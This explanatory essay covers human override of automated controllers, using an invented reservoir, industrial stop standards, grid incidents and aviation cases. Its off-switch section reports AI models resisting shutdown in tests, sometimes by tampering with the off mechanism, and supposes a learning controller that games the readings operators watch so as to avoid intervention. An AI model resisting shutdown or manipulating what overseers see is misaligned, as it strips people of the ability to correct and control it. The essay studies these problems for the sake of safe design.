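The transfer to manual control comes next, and it should not jolt the machinery. Engineers call this *bumpless transfer*. Suppose the controller is releasing 120 cubic metres a second and the manual dial is still set to 40. When the operator switches to manual, the river loses two-thirds of its flow as fast as the gates can close, which may strand fish. To prevent this, the manual setting usually copies the current release until the operator changes it.

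Taking over can also cause a jolt if the controller has been making a correction the operator didn't notice. On another China Airlines flight, the autopilot compensated for a failed engine by lowering the left wing, so the crew did not see the problem. When they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived steeply. An operator taking over therefore needs to know both the current settings and what the controller has been compensating for.

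*Fallback control* is the simpler automatic or manual control that takes over from the main controller. The operator needs confirmation that it has taken over. With a water gate, for example, a message that the command was sent is weak confirmation, because the gate may have jammed. A position sensor on the gate is better, and a downstream flow gauge provides a second check. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend always displaying the current mode, so that nobody has to remember who or what is in control.

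Returning to automatic control can cause another jolt. Many controllers add up past errors to remove a steady offset, like the simplified car's slight shortfall in speed. Suppose the reservoir's controller raises the release by 40 cubic metres a second for each hour that the lake stands a metre too high. If an operator deliberately holds the lake half a metre too high for three hours, the controller accumulates a correction of 60 cubic metres a second. The release will jump by that much when automatic control resumes, unless the controller has been tracking the operator's setting during that time.

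### Emergency stops and the danger of cutting power

Factories have the most developed rules for override. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action can start. It must be available at all times and override every other function, without impairing other protection such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The stop stays in force until somebody deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. The standard treats the emergency stop as a backup, so a designer can't fit one instead of a guard.

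IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (2016), covers the electrical equipment of machines and includes three categories of stop. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them under the standard's European name, and Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* describes the same categories in the American standard NFPA 79.

| Stop category | What happens to the power | Suitable for an emergency? |
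|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once, and the machine stops without control | Yes |
| 1 | It stays on while the machine makes a controlled stop, then goes off | Yes |
| 2 | It stays on during and after a controlled stop | No |

The last column follows wenglor's *Stop Category*, which reserves category 2 for changing the operating mode. The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on the risk. A heavy spinning part may stop sooner if the motor has power to brake it.

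These categories suit machines that are dangerous because they move. A saw is safe once it has stopped, but servers keep producing heat after their cooling stops, and a river keeps flowing into a lake whose gates have lost power. In solar geoengineering, a sudden stop would cause the termination shock. ISO 13850 allows for such cases by excluding machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce, and the regulation on EUR-Lex makes a similar exception where a stop would not allow "the special measures required to deal with the risk".

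A reservoir may still need an ordinary emergency stop on each gate, in case the machinery catches a maintenance worker's arm. That button should stop only its own gate. ISO permits this because stopping all linked machinery can create new hazards. The override that protects the valley is a separate control with a different effect.

ISO 13850 requires that people be able to decide to use an emergency stop without first considering what will follow. This is a good test for that second control too. An operator who had to work out the hydraulics before pressing the button would lose the minutes it was meant to save. At the reservoir, the requirement is met only if the fallback is safe in any conditions in which somebody might press the button.

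### Frozen gates in a flood

Suppose the override at the invented reservoir only holds the gates where they are. The lake is at 98 m when a five-hour storm begins to bring in 300 cubic metres of water a second. The operator distrusts the controller and presses the override button.

| Release after the override | Lake after five hours | Town | Dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 40 | Over the crest, after 4.3 hours | Dry until the dam overflows | In danger |
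| Frozen at 150 | 99.35 m | Dry, at its limit | Safe |
| Frozen at 200 | 98.9 m | Flooded throughout | Safe |
| Simple fallback rule | About 99.4 m | Dry | Safe |

The same button can protect the valley, flood the town or endanger the dam, depending on where the gates are. At the start of a storm, the gates are most likely to be at the normal release of 40, which is dangerous.

The fallback rule in the last row sets the release using only the lake's level, without a forecast. The release is 40 at 98 m, rises steadily to 150 at 98.3 m and stays at 150 above that. It never falls below the 10 that the fish need. In the storm, the release reaches 150 after about 50 minutes. The rule earns little from electricity, but an engineer can check it on one sheet of paper. If the storm went on for about seven hours, the lake would reach the crest, so the rule needs a further instruction, such as opening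 the gates fully above a certain level. That instruction must follow the ranking of dam and town that people have already agreed.

If people override the controller because the level sensor has failed, a fallback rule that uses the same sensor will repeat the mistake. After an error like the one at Taum Sauk, the rule would release too little water. The fallback needs a second sensor of another type, or an operator who can read a painted gauge on the dam.

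The fallback also needs regular tests, as does the switch to it. Google's cooling system has conventional rules on standby, but such rules may no longer fit the plant after years without use. The trials by Luo and colleagues avoided this problem almost by accident, because switching between controllers every day tested both the fallback and the switch dozens of times. A reservoir's operators could run the fallback for one day a month in dry weather and rehearse floods in a simulator.

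### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

*Operational technology* is the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, including those in dams, factories and power stations. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025, mainly covers machine learning, large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and AI agents. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine represent seven countries.

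CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of physical equipment when no human is in the loop. Every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that reverts to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for switching back to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs become less accurate or safe. They should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and keep up the manual skills this requires. The agencies think large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

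The guidance is voluntary and leaves the thresholds to each operator. Its advice about a human in the loop is hard to apply to a controller that acts every minute. The agencies partly recognise this, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to trigger human intervention, which is more practical than asking someone to approve every action. At the reservoir, the controller could run freely in ordinary weather and call an operator when two level sensors disagree by more than 5 cm. If nobody answered within a few minutes, the fallback would take over.

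### How well people override

People can err by failing to override a faulty machine or by overriding a sound one. The first error often comes from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and ignore evidence against it. In one experiment, every pilot who got a false automatic warning to shut down an engine did so, although in interviews the same pilots insisted they would only have reduced its power. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that warned them of possible collisions. When the aid failed near the end, far fewer of them spotted the danger than when they worked without it.

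Another study of pilots found that a second crew member made no difference to automation bias. Making people accountable for their accuracy has reduced it. Training has had mixed results. In some studies, people followed fewer wrong instructions after training but still missed problems that the machine had missed. Student pilots, however, did learn to miss fewer of these.

Operators can also reject good automation. Their trust tends to drop after they first see a machine fail, and it recovers slowly, so they may override a controller unnecessarily for months after one bad release. Measures against automation bias can make this worse, since slower and more careful users in *Raising the Stakes* also rejected more of the correct advice.

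People also forget to end overrides. A building operator might force a fan to run continuously on a hot afternoon and leave it running for months, which maintenance engineers know as a common fault. If the building needs the fan for 60 hours a week, the forgotten override makes it run for 168. Overrides for comfort should therefore expire after a few hours. For safety overrides, repeated reminders are safer than automatic expiry, which could return the machinery to a faulty controller while everyone is asleep.

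The broadest evidence about people and AI working together comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone. The combination did worse most clearly on tasks that involved making decisions. It tended to beat both partners when people alone were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI when the AI alone was better. AI has improved greatly since those experiments, so cases where the AI alone is better are probably more common now.

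### Should people lose the override?

One might conclude that engineers should remove the override once a controller is better than its operators, because each human correction would then be more likely to do harm than good.

The meta-analysis supports part of that argument, but it measured average performance on tasks. An override mainly matters in rare cases with very large losses, which barely affect an average. Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in 1,000 days, causing a loss of 1,000 units, and operators prevent half of such failures. The override then saves 500 units on average. Suppose that on 50 of those days, operators also override the controller when it is working properly.

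| Cost of each unnecessary override | Total cost in 1,000 days | Net effect of having an override |
|---|---|---|
| 2, with a good fallback | 100 | Gain of 400 |
| 10 | 500 | Breaks even |
| 20, with a poor fallback | 1,000 | Loss of 500 |

Operators judge the controller equally badly in every row, but the override is worth having in one row and harmful in another. This is a reason to improve the fallback before considering whether to remove the override.

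Even with the good fallback, the override in this example is no longer worth having if the controller fails dangerously less than once in 5,000 days. But to be 95 per cent confident that the controller is that reliable, people would need about 15,000 days without a dangerous failure, or 41 years at one reservoir. Results from other sites could shorten the wait, but those sites have different rivers and sensors. However reliable the controller is, people may also want to override it because they have changed their minds about what it should do.

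There is a good case for removing human control from some functions. When a grid collapses in 90 seconds, an operator who can block the automatic voltage equipment is more likely to do harm than good. Designers can also restrict dangerous commands, for instance by requiring a second confirmation before an operator releases more than 150 cubic metres of water a second. An override of the main controller should not let people disable the separate protection that backs it up. At Taum Sauk, somebody had raised the backup probes that should have stopped the pumps.

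### The off-switch game

So far the controller has had no influence over its own override. A more capable machine might have some, and almost any goal could give it a reason to prevent an override, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, in some cases by tampering with the mechanism meant to switch them off.

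*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would have a reason to leave its off-switch alone. In the paper's model, the machine tries to benefit a person but is unsure what the person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

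0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

Switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers to a perfect overseer, the overseer allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine does best by keeping the switch, because the overseer's decision gives it information it lacks.

Now suppose that the overseer errs at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth

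0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This is better than switching off as long as e is below 3/7 (about 43 per cent), so a machine this uncertain should defer even to a rather poor overseer. If it becomes more confident that the action is good, the overseer has to be much better for deferring to be worthwhile.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Error rate below which deferring is best |
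|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | −2 | 6 | 43 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2 per cent |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. With a perfectly rational overseer, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the machine is certain of the action's value, deferring is optimal only if the overseer is rational. They also give a formula for a machine whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ²:

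incentive to defer = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r measures how strongly the overseer's approval depends on the action's true value, and c is the chance that the overseer reverses the machine's best guess. If the overseer presses the button at random, r is zero and the machine only loses by deferring. Their example is that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off-switch.

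### Objections to the game

Designers can't solve the problem just by making the machine very unsure. In the model, a machine with more doubt than the evidence justifies defers more but becomes less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need for balance. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that some uncertainty is necessary, though not necessarily sufficient, for the machine to leave its off switch under the control of a person who makes mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a fuller target: the machine should shut down when someone presses the button, neither cause nor prevent the pressing, and otherwise do its job well. Many researchers have found it hard to design a machine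 that does all of this.

A bigger difficulty for environmental control loops is that the machine often has information the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that the machine may then do better by avoiding shutdown, even if the overseer is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of an operating system the computer has. The AI lacks this information but can detect whether the deletion code is old or new.

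| Value of running the code | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the AI always waits, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to 1.75. A controller with a thousand sensors will often have information the operator lacks, and the operator may see campers on the riverbank that no sensor detects. Sharing everything would solve the problem, because either side can safely decide alone once it has all the other's information. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which partial fixes, such as giving the person more information or allowing limited communication, made the AI defer less.

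The basic game also has no penalty for waiting. In the row with a 95 per cent chance, deferring to a perfect overseer gains only 1 over acting at once, so a delay that lowers the payoff by more than 1 removes the reason to wait. In a flood, a delay can easily do that much harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit of the game, in which the machine can learn what people want only from the overseer. If the machine had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what people want, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the result depends on the machine having well-founded doubt about its goal and a correct model of the people who supply that goal. A machine that treats its goal as settled has no such reason to defer. The game therefore describes an incentive that designers might create, but does not show that any existing system has it.

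A much simpler first precaution at the reservoir is to give the override its own wiring to the gates, so that no command from the controller can block it. The controller's incentives then matter less, though they still matter if it learns from experience. A learning controller that receives less reward during overrides might learn to keep the displayed readings just below the level at which operators step in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a partial remedy by Orseau and Armstrong, who worked out conditions under which some learning methods reach the same behaviour they would have reached without interruptions.

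## Who holds the authority to override

Separate wiring stops the controller from blocking an override, but a person still has to start one. Suppose the gates at the example reservoir open fully by mistake. The night engineer can reach the override switch but phones for permission first, because the owner has never decided who has the authority to use it. If two managers have to agree and each call takes four minutes, an extra 24,000 cubic metres of flood water flows toward the town during the calls.

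### Ability, authority, responsibility and liability

*Ability* means having what a job requires, including skill, information, tools, staff and time. *Authority* is permission to act. *Responsibility* is a duty to deal with something beforehand and to answer for it afterwards. *Liability* is a legal obligation to pay for harm or accept a penalty, and it can fall on a company or an insurer that was not operating the system.

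Trouble starts when someone has one of these without the others.

| Held alone | At the invented reservoir | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | A mechanic can work the gates by hand but has no permission to | The mechanic waits, or acts and risks dismissal |
| Authority | A director in another city may order any release but can't see the lake | Orders arrive late or make things worse |
| Responsibility | A supervisor must keep the town dry, but only the electricity traders may change the release | The supervisor takes the blame for the traders' decisions |
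| Liability | An insurer pays for flood damage | The town gets money, but nobody closes the gates |

Nobody should have more authority than they can handle, or be responsible for anything outside their authority. Liability is different. It often makes sense for the owner to pay for an engineer's mistake, because the owner has more money and can buy a second sensor.

Authority to operate the gates is also separate from authority to change who operates them. An airline's co-pilot may fly the aircraft, but the captain can take over at any time. At the reservoir, any engineer on duty might be allowed to take over the gates from the controller, but need a colleague's agreement before handing them back. Only handing back would require agreement because a delay there usually loses just some electricity, whereas a delay in taking over can flood the town.

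### What an assignment has to state

An assignment of override authority needs at least seven entries.

| Entry | At the invented reservoir |
|---|---|
| Role | The duty engineer in the dam's control room |
| Actions covered | Switching to the fallback rule, or setting any release from 10 to 150 cubic metres a second. Above 150, only as the agreed ranking of dam and town allows |
| Trigger | Must act if the release leaves its limits or the level sensors disagree by more than 5 cm. May act whenever the controller seems to be wrong |
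| Duration | Until engineers end it, with a reminder every hour |
| Who is told | The town's emergency office and the owner, straight after the action |
| Who may reverse it | The duty engineer and a second engineer, together |
| Who stands in | A deputy on site, if the duty engineer doesn't answer an alarm within a minute. After another minute, the fallback rule takes over |

The trigger combines a duty to act on listed conditions with a permission to act on judgement, because neither is enough alone. An engineer limited to the list could not cut the release to protect campers on the riverbank while every reading was normal. A nervous junior relying only on judgement would have no rule to cite when the owner asked why the turbines had stopped.

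The authority to override is assigned to a role because people sleep, take holidays and resign, but one identifiable person has to hold that role at any moment. A week has 168 hours, so filling the role continuously takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and at least five to allow for illness and holidays. An owner with only two engineers to fill the role can cover less than half the week.

Some power companies have assigned emergency authority incompletely. White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*, a law firm's summaries of penalty cases, report that Arlington Valley had authorised its operators to take emergency action only by word of mouth. Another set of *NERC Case Notes*, on cutting off customers in an emergency, describes operators in Rochester who had full authority to do this but no plan for it. The Louisiana Energy and Power Authority had never authorised its operators to order such cuts.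 Regulators rated the risk as minimal in all three cases, partly because the Louisiana system was small and Arlington Valley's operators knew they could act.

### The right to cut off customers

*Load shedding* means deliberately cutting power to some customers to protect the rest of the grid. Operators do it when demand exceeds supply across a whole area, or when a line or transformer is so overloaded that it risks permanent damage, according to *When manual load shedding is necessary* by MRO, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC. The decision is hard to make alone because the harm is immediate and certain, and an operator who prevents a larger blackout can't easily prove that the cut was necessary.

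NERC's older rule, TOP-001-1, required "clear decision-making authority" to act in an emergency. *Transmission Operations*, a later version (TOP-001-6), drops that wording and imposes a duty instead. Each transmission operator "shall act to maintain the reliability" of its area, directly or by instructing others. Power plants and local distribution companies must obey unless the instruction is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal requirements, in which case they must report that they can't comply. The transmission operator must also inform its regional coordinator and affected neighbours of any operations that could lead to an emergency, but the standard doesn't require their permission. A separate emergency standard, posted by PJM (2026), a grid coordinator in the eastern United States, requires plans to provide for manual load shedding under an operator's control.

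In these rules, a "transmission operator" is a company. TOP-001-6 requires companies to give their control room staff the authority to approve planned maintenance of monitoring and control equipment. It does not require companies to give staff the authority to act in an emergency, and it has no rule on who takes over when the person on duty is absent. Company procedures can fill these gaps. Where they do not, a company could have a clear duty to act while its staff are unsure which of them is allowed to.

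The authority to override is also limited, because an override should not use up the automatic protection that would be needed if it failed. If an operator has already manually disconnected the customers that automatic load shedding relies on, the automatic system has less load left to disconnect. NERC (2022) describes a requirement to minimize the overlap between manual and automatic load shedding for this reason.

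### Why nobody shed load in Ohio in 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarms in FirstEnergy's control room fail, and the operators don't notice |
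| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32 | A second line does the same |
| 15:41 | So does a third |
| About 15:45 | The shift supervisor tells a manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth line, Sammis–Star, disconnects because of overload and low voltage |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units have shut down across the region |

The Sammis–Star line was the last point at which people could have prevented the cascade. The Task Force's engineers calculated that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron would have reduced the load on that line from 120 to 101 per cent of its rating and restored the voltage to an acceptable level. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW, so deliberately cutting about 2.4 per cent as much would have prevented it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, Allison Silverstein, an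 adviser to FERC's chairman, said that with such a cut "it would have been a local Ohio problem".

FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to make it but didn't, because for most of the afternoon they didn't know that anything was wrong. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* describes how computer staff restarted a failed server without telling the operators or checking that the alarms worked. The operators would normally have received scores of routine alarms over the next 90 minutes, but they didn't find the silence suspicious. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant telephoned three times about its voltage, and a neighbouring utility reported a failed line, but one operator concluded that it must be "somebody else's problem".

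FirstEnergy's operators would also have struggled to carry out the cut. The company had no automatic load shedding in the area and few circuit breakers that it could open remotely. Its emergency plans were designed mainly for energy shortages, in which staff go out to substations and switch groups of customers off in turn. White & Case reports that after a 2008 incident in Utah, the utility PacifiCorp received an order to cut 300 MW and managed 183 MW in about 14 minutes. At that pace, 1,500 MW would take nearly two hours, and FirstEnergy had about 20 minutes left when its supervisor raised the alarm. The comparison is rough because the two companies had different equipment, but it suggests that alert operators with full authority might still have failed unless they had started soon after 15:05. They also wouldn't have known how much to cut, because the 1,500 MW figure was worked out afterwards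 and the necessary cut grew as more lines failed.

MISO, the regional coordinator, was responsible for overseeing FirstEnergy's reliability, but FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO the necessary authority. The Task Force concluded that MISO should have given orders anyway. That seems reasonable when a coordinator can see the danger, since an unnecessary order would have done far less harm than the blackout. But MISO was working with outdated information and did not see the danger. NERC found more generally that coordinators and utilities disagreed about who held which responsibilities and authorities.

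The Task Force also recommended protecting operators who shed load under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation, and asked legislators and regulators to affirm publicly that doing so is not a sign of failure. It worried that operators might otherwise hesitate. Its own account of 2003 gives little support for this worry, since the operators didn't recognise the emergency. The recommendation addresses a different danger, that an operator recognises the emergency but fears the consequences of acting.

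The law offers some protection, but mainly to companies. Bloomberg Law's *Can You Sue When the Power Goes Out?* (2021) describes broad protections for power companies in most weather-related blackouts. Under *10 C.F.R. § 205.390*, the US Department of Energy will not treat actions necessary to obey a federal grid emergency order as breaches of reliability standards. Neither protection stops an employer from dismissing the operator who cut the power.

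During the extreme cold of February 2021, operators used this authority to carry out what NERC (2023) calls the largest controlled load shedding in US history. Millions of people were left in the dark and cold, so the authority to cut off power is itself dangerous.

### The Kenzie Creek penalty

On the evening of 23 June 2010, equipment failures overloaded a power line near Benton Harbor in Michigan. The line belonged to AEP, the neighbouring utility that had telephoned FirstEnergy in 2003. PJM told an AEP operator to open a circuit breaker. According to White & Case, the operator offered to pass the request to a second AEP control centre, which said it would have to check with a third. When they discussed another breaker, the operator asked a colleague at the second centre how they felt about opening it, then agreed not to open any more until a supervisor arrived.

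The guidelines allowed five minutes to correct an overload this severe. AEP took 15 minutes to act, and the line stayed above the limit for another 50 minutes because its action did too little. The line remained above a lower emergency limit for just over three hours. AEP tried rerouting the power but did not cut off customers, and in some areas it lacked the remote controls to do so quickly. Investigators found that its operator had not shown the clear decision-making authority that the rules required, a problem that lasted until October 2012.

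AEP paid a total of $225,000 for ten violations, including failing to shed load. The penalty fell on the company, which could rewrite its procedures and install remote controls, rather than on the operator who had hesitated. Fining the company for inaction complements the protection that the Task Force wanted, which would make it safer for employees to act. Together, the two measures could encourage operators to cut people off too readily. Limiting the protection to cuts made under approved guidelines reduces that risk.

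After a failure in southern California, regulators also penalised CAISO, which coordinates most of the state's grid, because the utility Southern California Edison could not shed load fast enough. Holding CAISO responsible is fairer if it could have tested the utility's equipment beforehand and insisted on improvements. Otherwise, it may have had responsibility without the ability to prevent the problem.

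### Conflicting commands at Überlingen

A person may also have to choose between conflicting commands from a human and a machine. On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on crossing courses at the same height over southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. About seven seconds later, their collision warning system told them to climb, while the system on the cargo plane told its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed the machine, so both aircraft descended and collided near Überlingen about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

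The two warning systems had coordinated their advice so that one aircraft would climb and the other descend. The controller could not see that advice and repeated his instruction. German investigators found that the international rules on such warnings were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Russian crew had some reason to think that the controller had priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, later made clear that pilots must follow the warning system if it conflicts with the controller's instruction.

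The warning system's command therefore takes precedence over the controller's, although a pilot still flies the aircraft. This fits the argument in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) that whether people must have final authority over automation depends on the context. In the last half minute before a collision, the warning systems have more recent information than the controller and can coordinate with each other. These advantages would not help them decide which aircraft should have priority on a busy route.

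At the reservoir, a protective limit on the gates should likewise take precedence over a telephone order from a distant office to release 180 cubic metres a second. But an engineer at the dam who can see that the limit relies on a broken sensor is better placed to decide than the office, and the assignment of authority should provide for that case. Above all, everyone should have learned the same order of precedence, since either rule might have saved the two aircraft if both crews and the controller had followed it.

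### Rivals, remote operators and impostors

Several people may also have a plausible claim to override the same machine. FERC describes reliability coordinators as having the highest level of authority on a power grid, and NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions* give them a duty to act directly or instruct others. Even when the ranking is clear, people can forget that someone outranks them. During a grid emergency on 2 February 2011, the Texas grid operator ERCOT ordered all generating units to stay online unless they were forced off. The Brazos cooperative switched off a 15 MW hydroelectric unit to save water, then noticed its mistake and found that the unit could not restart for 30 minutes.

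The same thing could happen at the reservoir. Suppose all its water leaves through the turbines, and the grid operator orders the dam's staff to stop them. If a law sets the minimum flow for the fish, NERC's exception for legal requirements lets the staff refuse. If the minimum is only the owner's policy, they would have to obey and look for another way to release the water. People who want a protected state to be maintained despite outside orders should therefore write it into law or a licence.

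People with competing claims to authority can also disagree about the facts. In 2003 FirstEnergy was using an emergency rating of 1,310 units for the Sammis–Star line, while its neighbour and the coordinators were using 1,076, so they could look at the same flow and disagree about whether it was an emergency. Under TOP-001-6, transmission operators must now apply the most restrictive limit when limits differ. This rule works well for two estimates of the same limit, but it doesn't help when two different limits conflict, as the limits for the dam and the town can in a flood.

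An operator in a distant control room depends on equipment that may fail at the same time as the controller. In November 2010 ERCOT told the Lone Wolf wind farms in Texas, through a company that scheduled their output, to generate less. A hardware failure stopped the remote system from doing this, and staff at the site were not following the instructions by hand until nearly three hours after the violation began. White & Case adds that ERCOT had to clarify during the afternoon that its instruction was a binding order. A remote operator of the reservoir would need somebody at the dam who gains override authority automatically when the connection fails, and who knows this without having to reach the remote office.

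The duty to obey quickly also makes it easier for impostors to give orders. In comments that NERC (2014) collected on its draft rules, the utility Central Lincoln objected that an order to cut off customers might come from a scammer who had read the standard online. It had proposed a way to verify such orders, but its transmission operator replied that this would not work in a real event, when all the telephone lines would probably be busy. Central Lincoln had to choose between obeying a possible impostor and risking a violation. The exceptions in TOP-001-6 do not include doubt about who is calling.

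A code that both sides change at the start of each shift would make calling back unnecessary. The proof required should depend on the harm a false order could do. At the reservoir, a caller who asks for the fallback rule needs to prove little, because a false request would do little harm. Anyone who asks for more than 150 cubic metres a second should have to prove much more, and the engineer at the dam should have the right to refuse.

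### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that makes a system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, these articles cover both the ability and the authority to intervene, which is better than requiring a stop button alone. However, they let the organisation decide what that authority includes, and they don't specifically protect overseers from retaliation for using it.

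The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text says these components protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. The category might therefore include an AI system that only checked for dangerous releases from the reservoir, but could exclude the main controller, even though it moves the gates every minute.

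The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses on that list. An operator planning around the Act needs to check which date is in force.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires much less. When a critical AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, the organisation using it must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes recognised standards into account. The bill as introduced would also have required the ability to disable the AI and return to human control, but the final text doesn't. A good policy would probably include an override and someone to use it, but a company could comply with the letter of the law without giving any named role the authority to override the AI.

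### Meaningful human control and moral crumple zones

Liu and Xu review the idea of meaningful human control, which is meant to describe what the person's presence has to achieve. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for it. *Tracking* means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, so the reservoir's release should change if people decide that young fish matter more. *Tracing* means that its behaviour leads back to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires somebody to approve each gate movement, so a fast loop could satisfy both.

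Tracing is open to abuse because an organisation can satisfy it on paper by naming someone as responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

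The controller at Überlingen was in roughly this position. He was working at two desks while his colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled part of his warning system and the main telephone lines. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court held the people who had arranged the work legally responsible, convicting four of the air traffic company's managers of negligent homicide.

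Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues more broadly that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that official policies expect of them, and that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. On this view, naming an overseer is worse than having none, because without one the owner might have had to fix the system.

This criticism is right about many assignments of responsibility. No duty engineer could close fully open gates in time to keep the town dry, so making the engineer responsible for that would only determine who gets blamed. But naming no one would not protect the town either, and someone needs the authority to act when the controller fails slowly enough for a person to intervene. Blaming an operator for missing an alarm that never sounded is little more useful than blaming a tree for touching a power line. NERC's investigators wrote that blaming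 the tree "serves no useful purpose", because people had decided how often to trim it.

A person assigned to override an automated system can actually do so if they have enough time, information, power and protection, and an owner can check all four before an accident. The engineer has enough time only for faults that pass the time-to-harm test, so the assignment should list those faults and leave the rest to automatic protection. Some of the engineer's information must come from instruments that don't fail when the controller does. The owner can test whether the engineer looks at the second gauge by running an unannounced drill with a false level reading.

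Power means the switch works and nobody has to give permission. A drill can test this too, by measuring how long the gates take to move after the alarm and recording every telephone call in between. At Kenzie Creek, such a drill would probably have exposed the chain of three control centres.

Protection means the engineer keeps their job after an honest override that turns out to have been unnecessary. It shouldn't cover someone who was drunk or who opened the gates as a joke. A written promise helps, but the owner's past behaviour is better evidence. If the last three engineers who used the override received formal warnings, the next one will call a manager first.

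Few assignments for very fast control loops would meet all four conditions. When an assignment does not, the owner should record that no person supervises that fault and take responsibility for the choice of gates, sensors and automatic limits. A regulator or the town could then object to the design before a flood, which they are unlikely to do if the paperwork lists an engineer as the supervisor.
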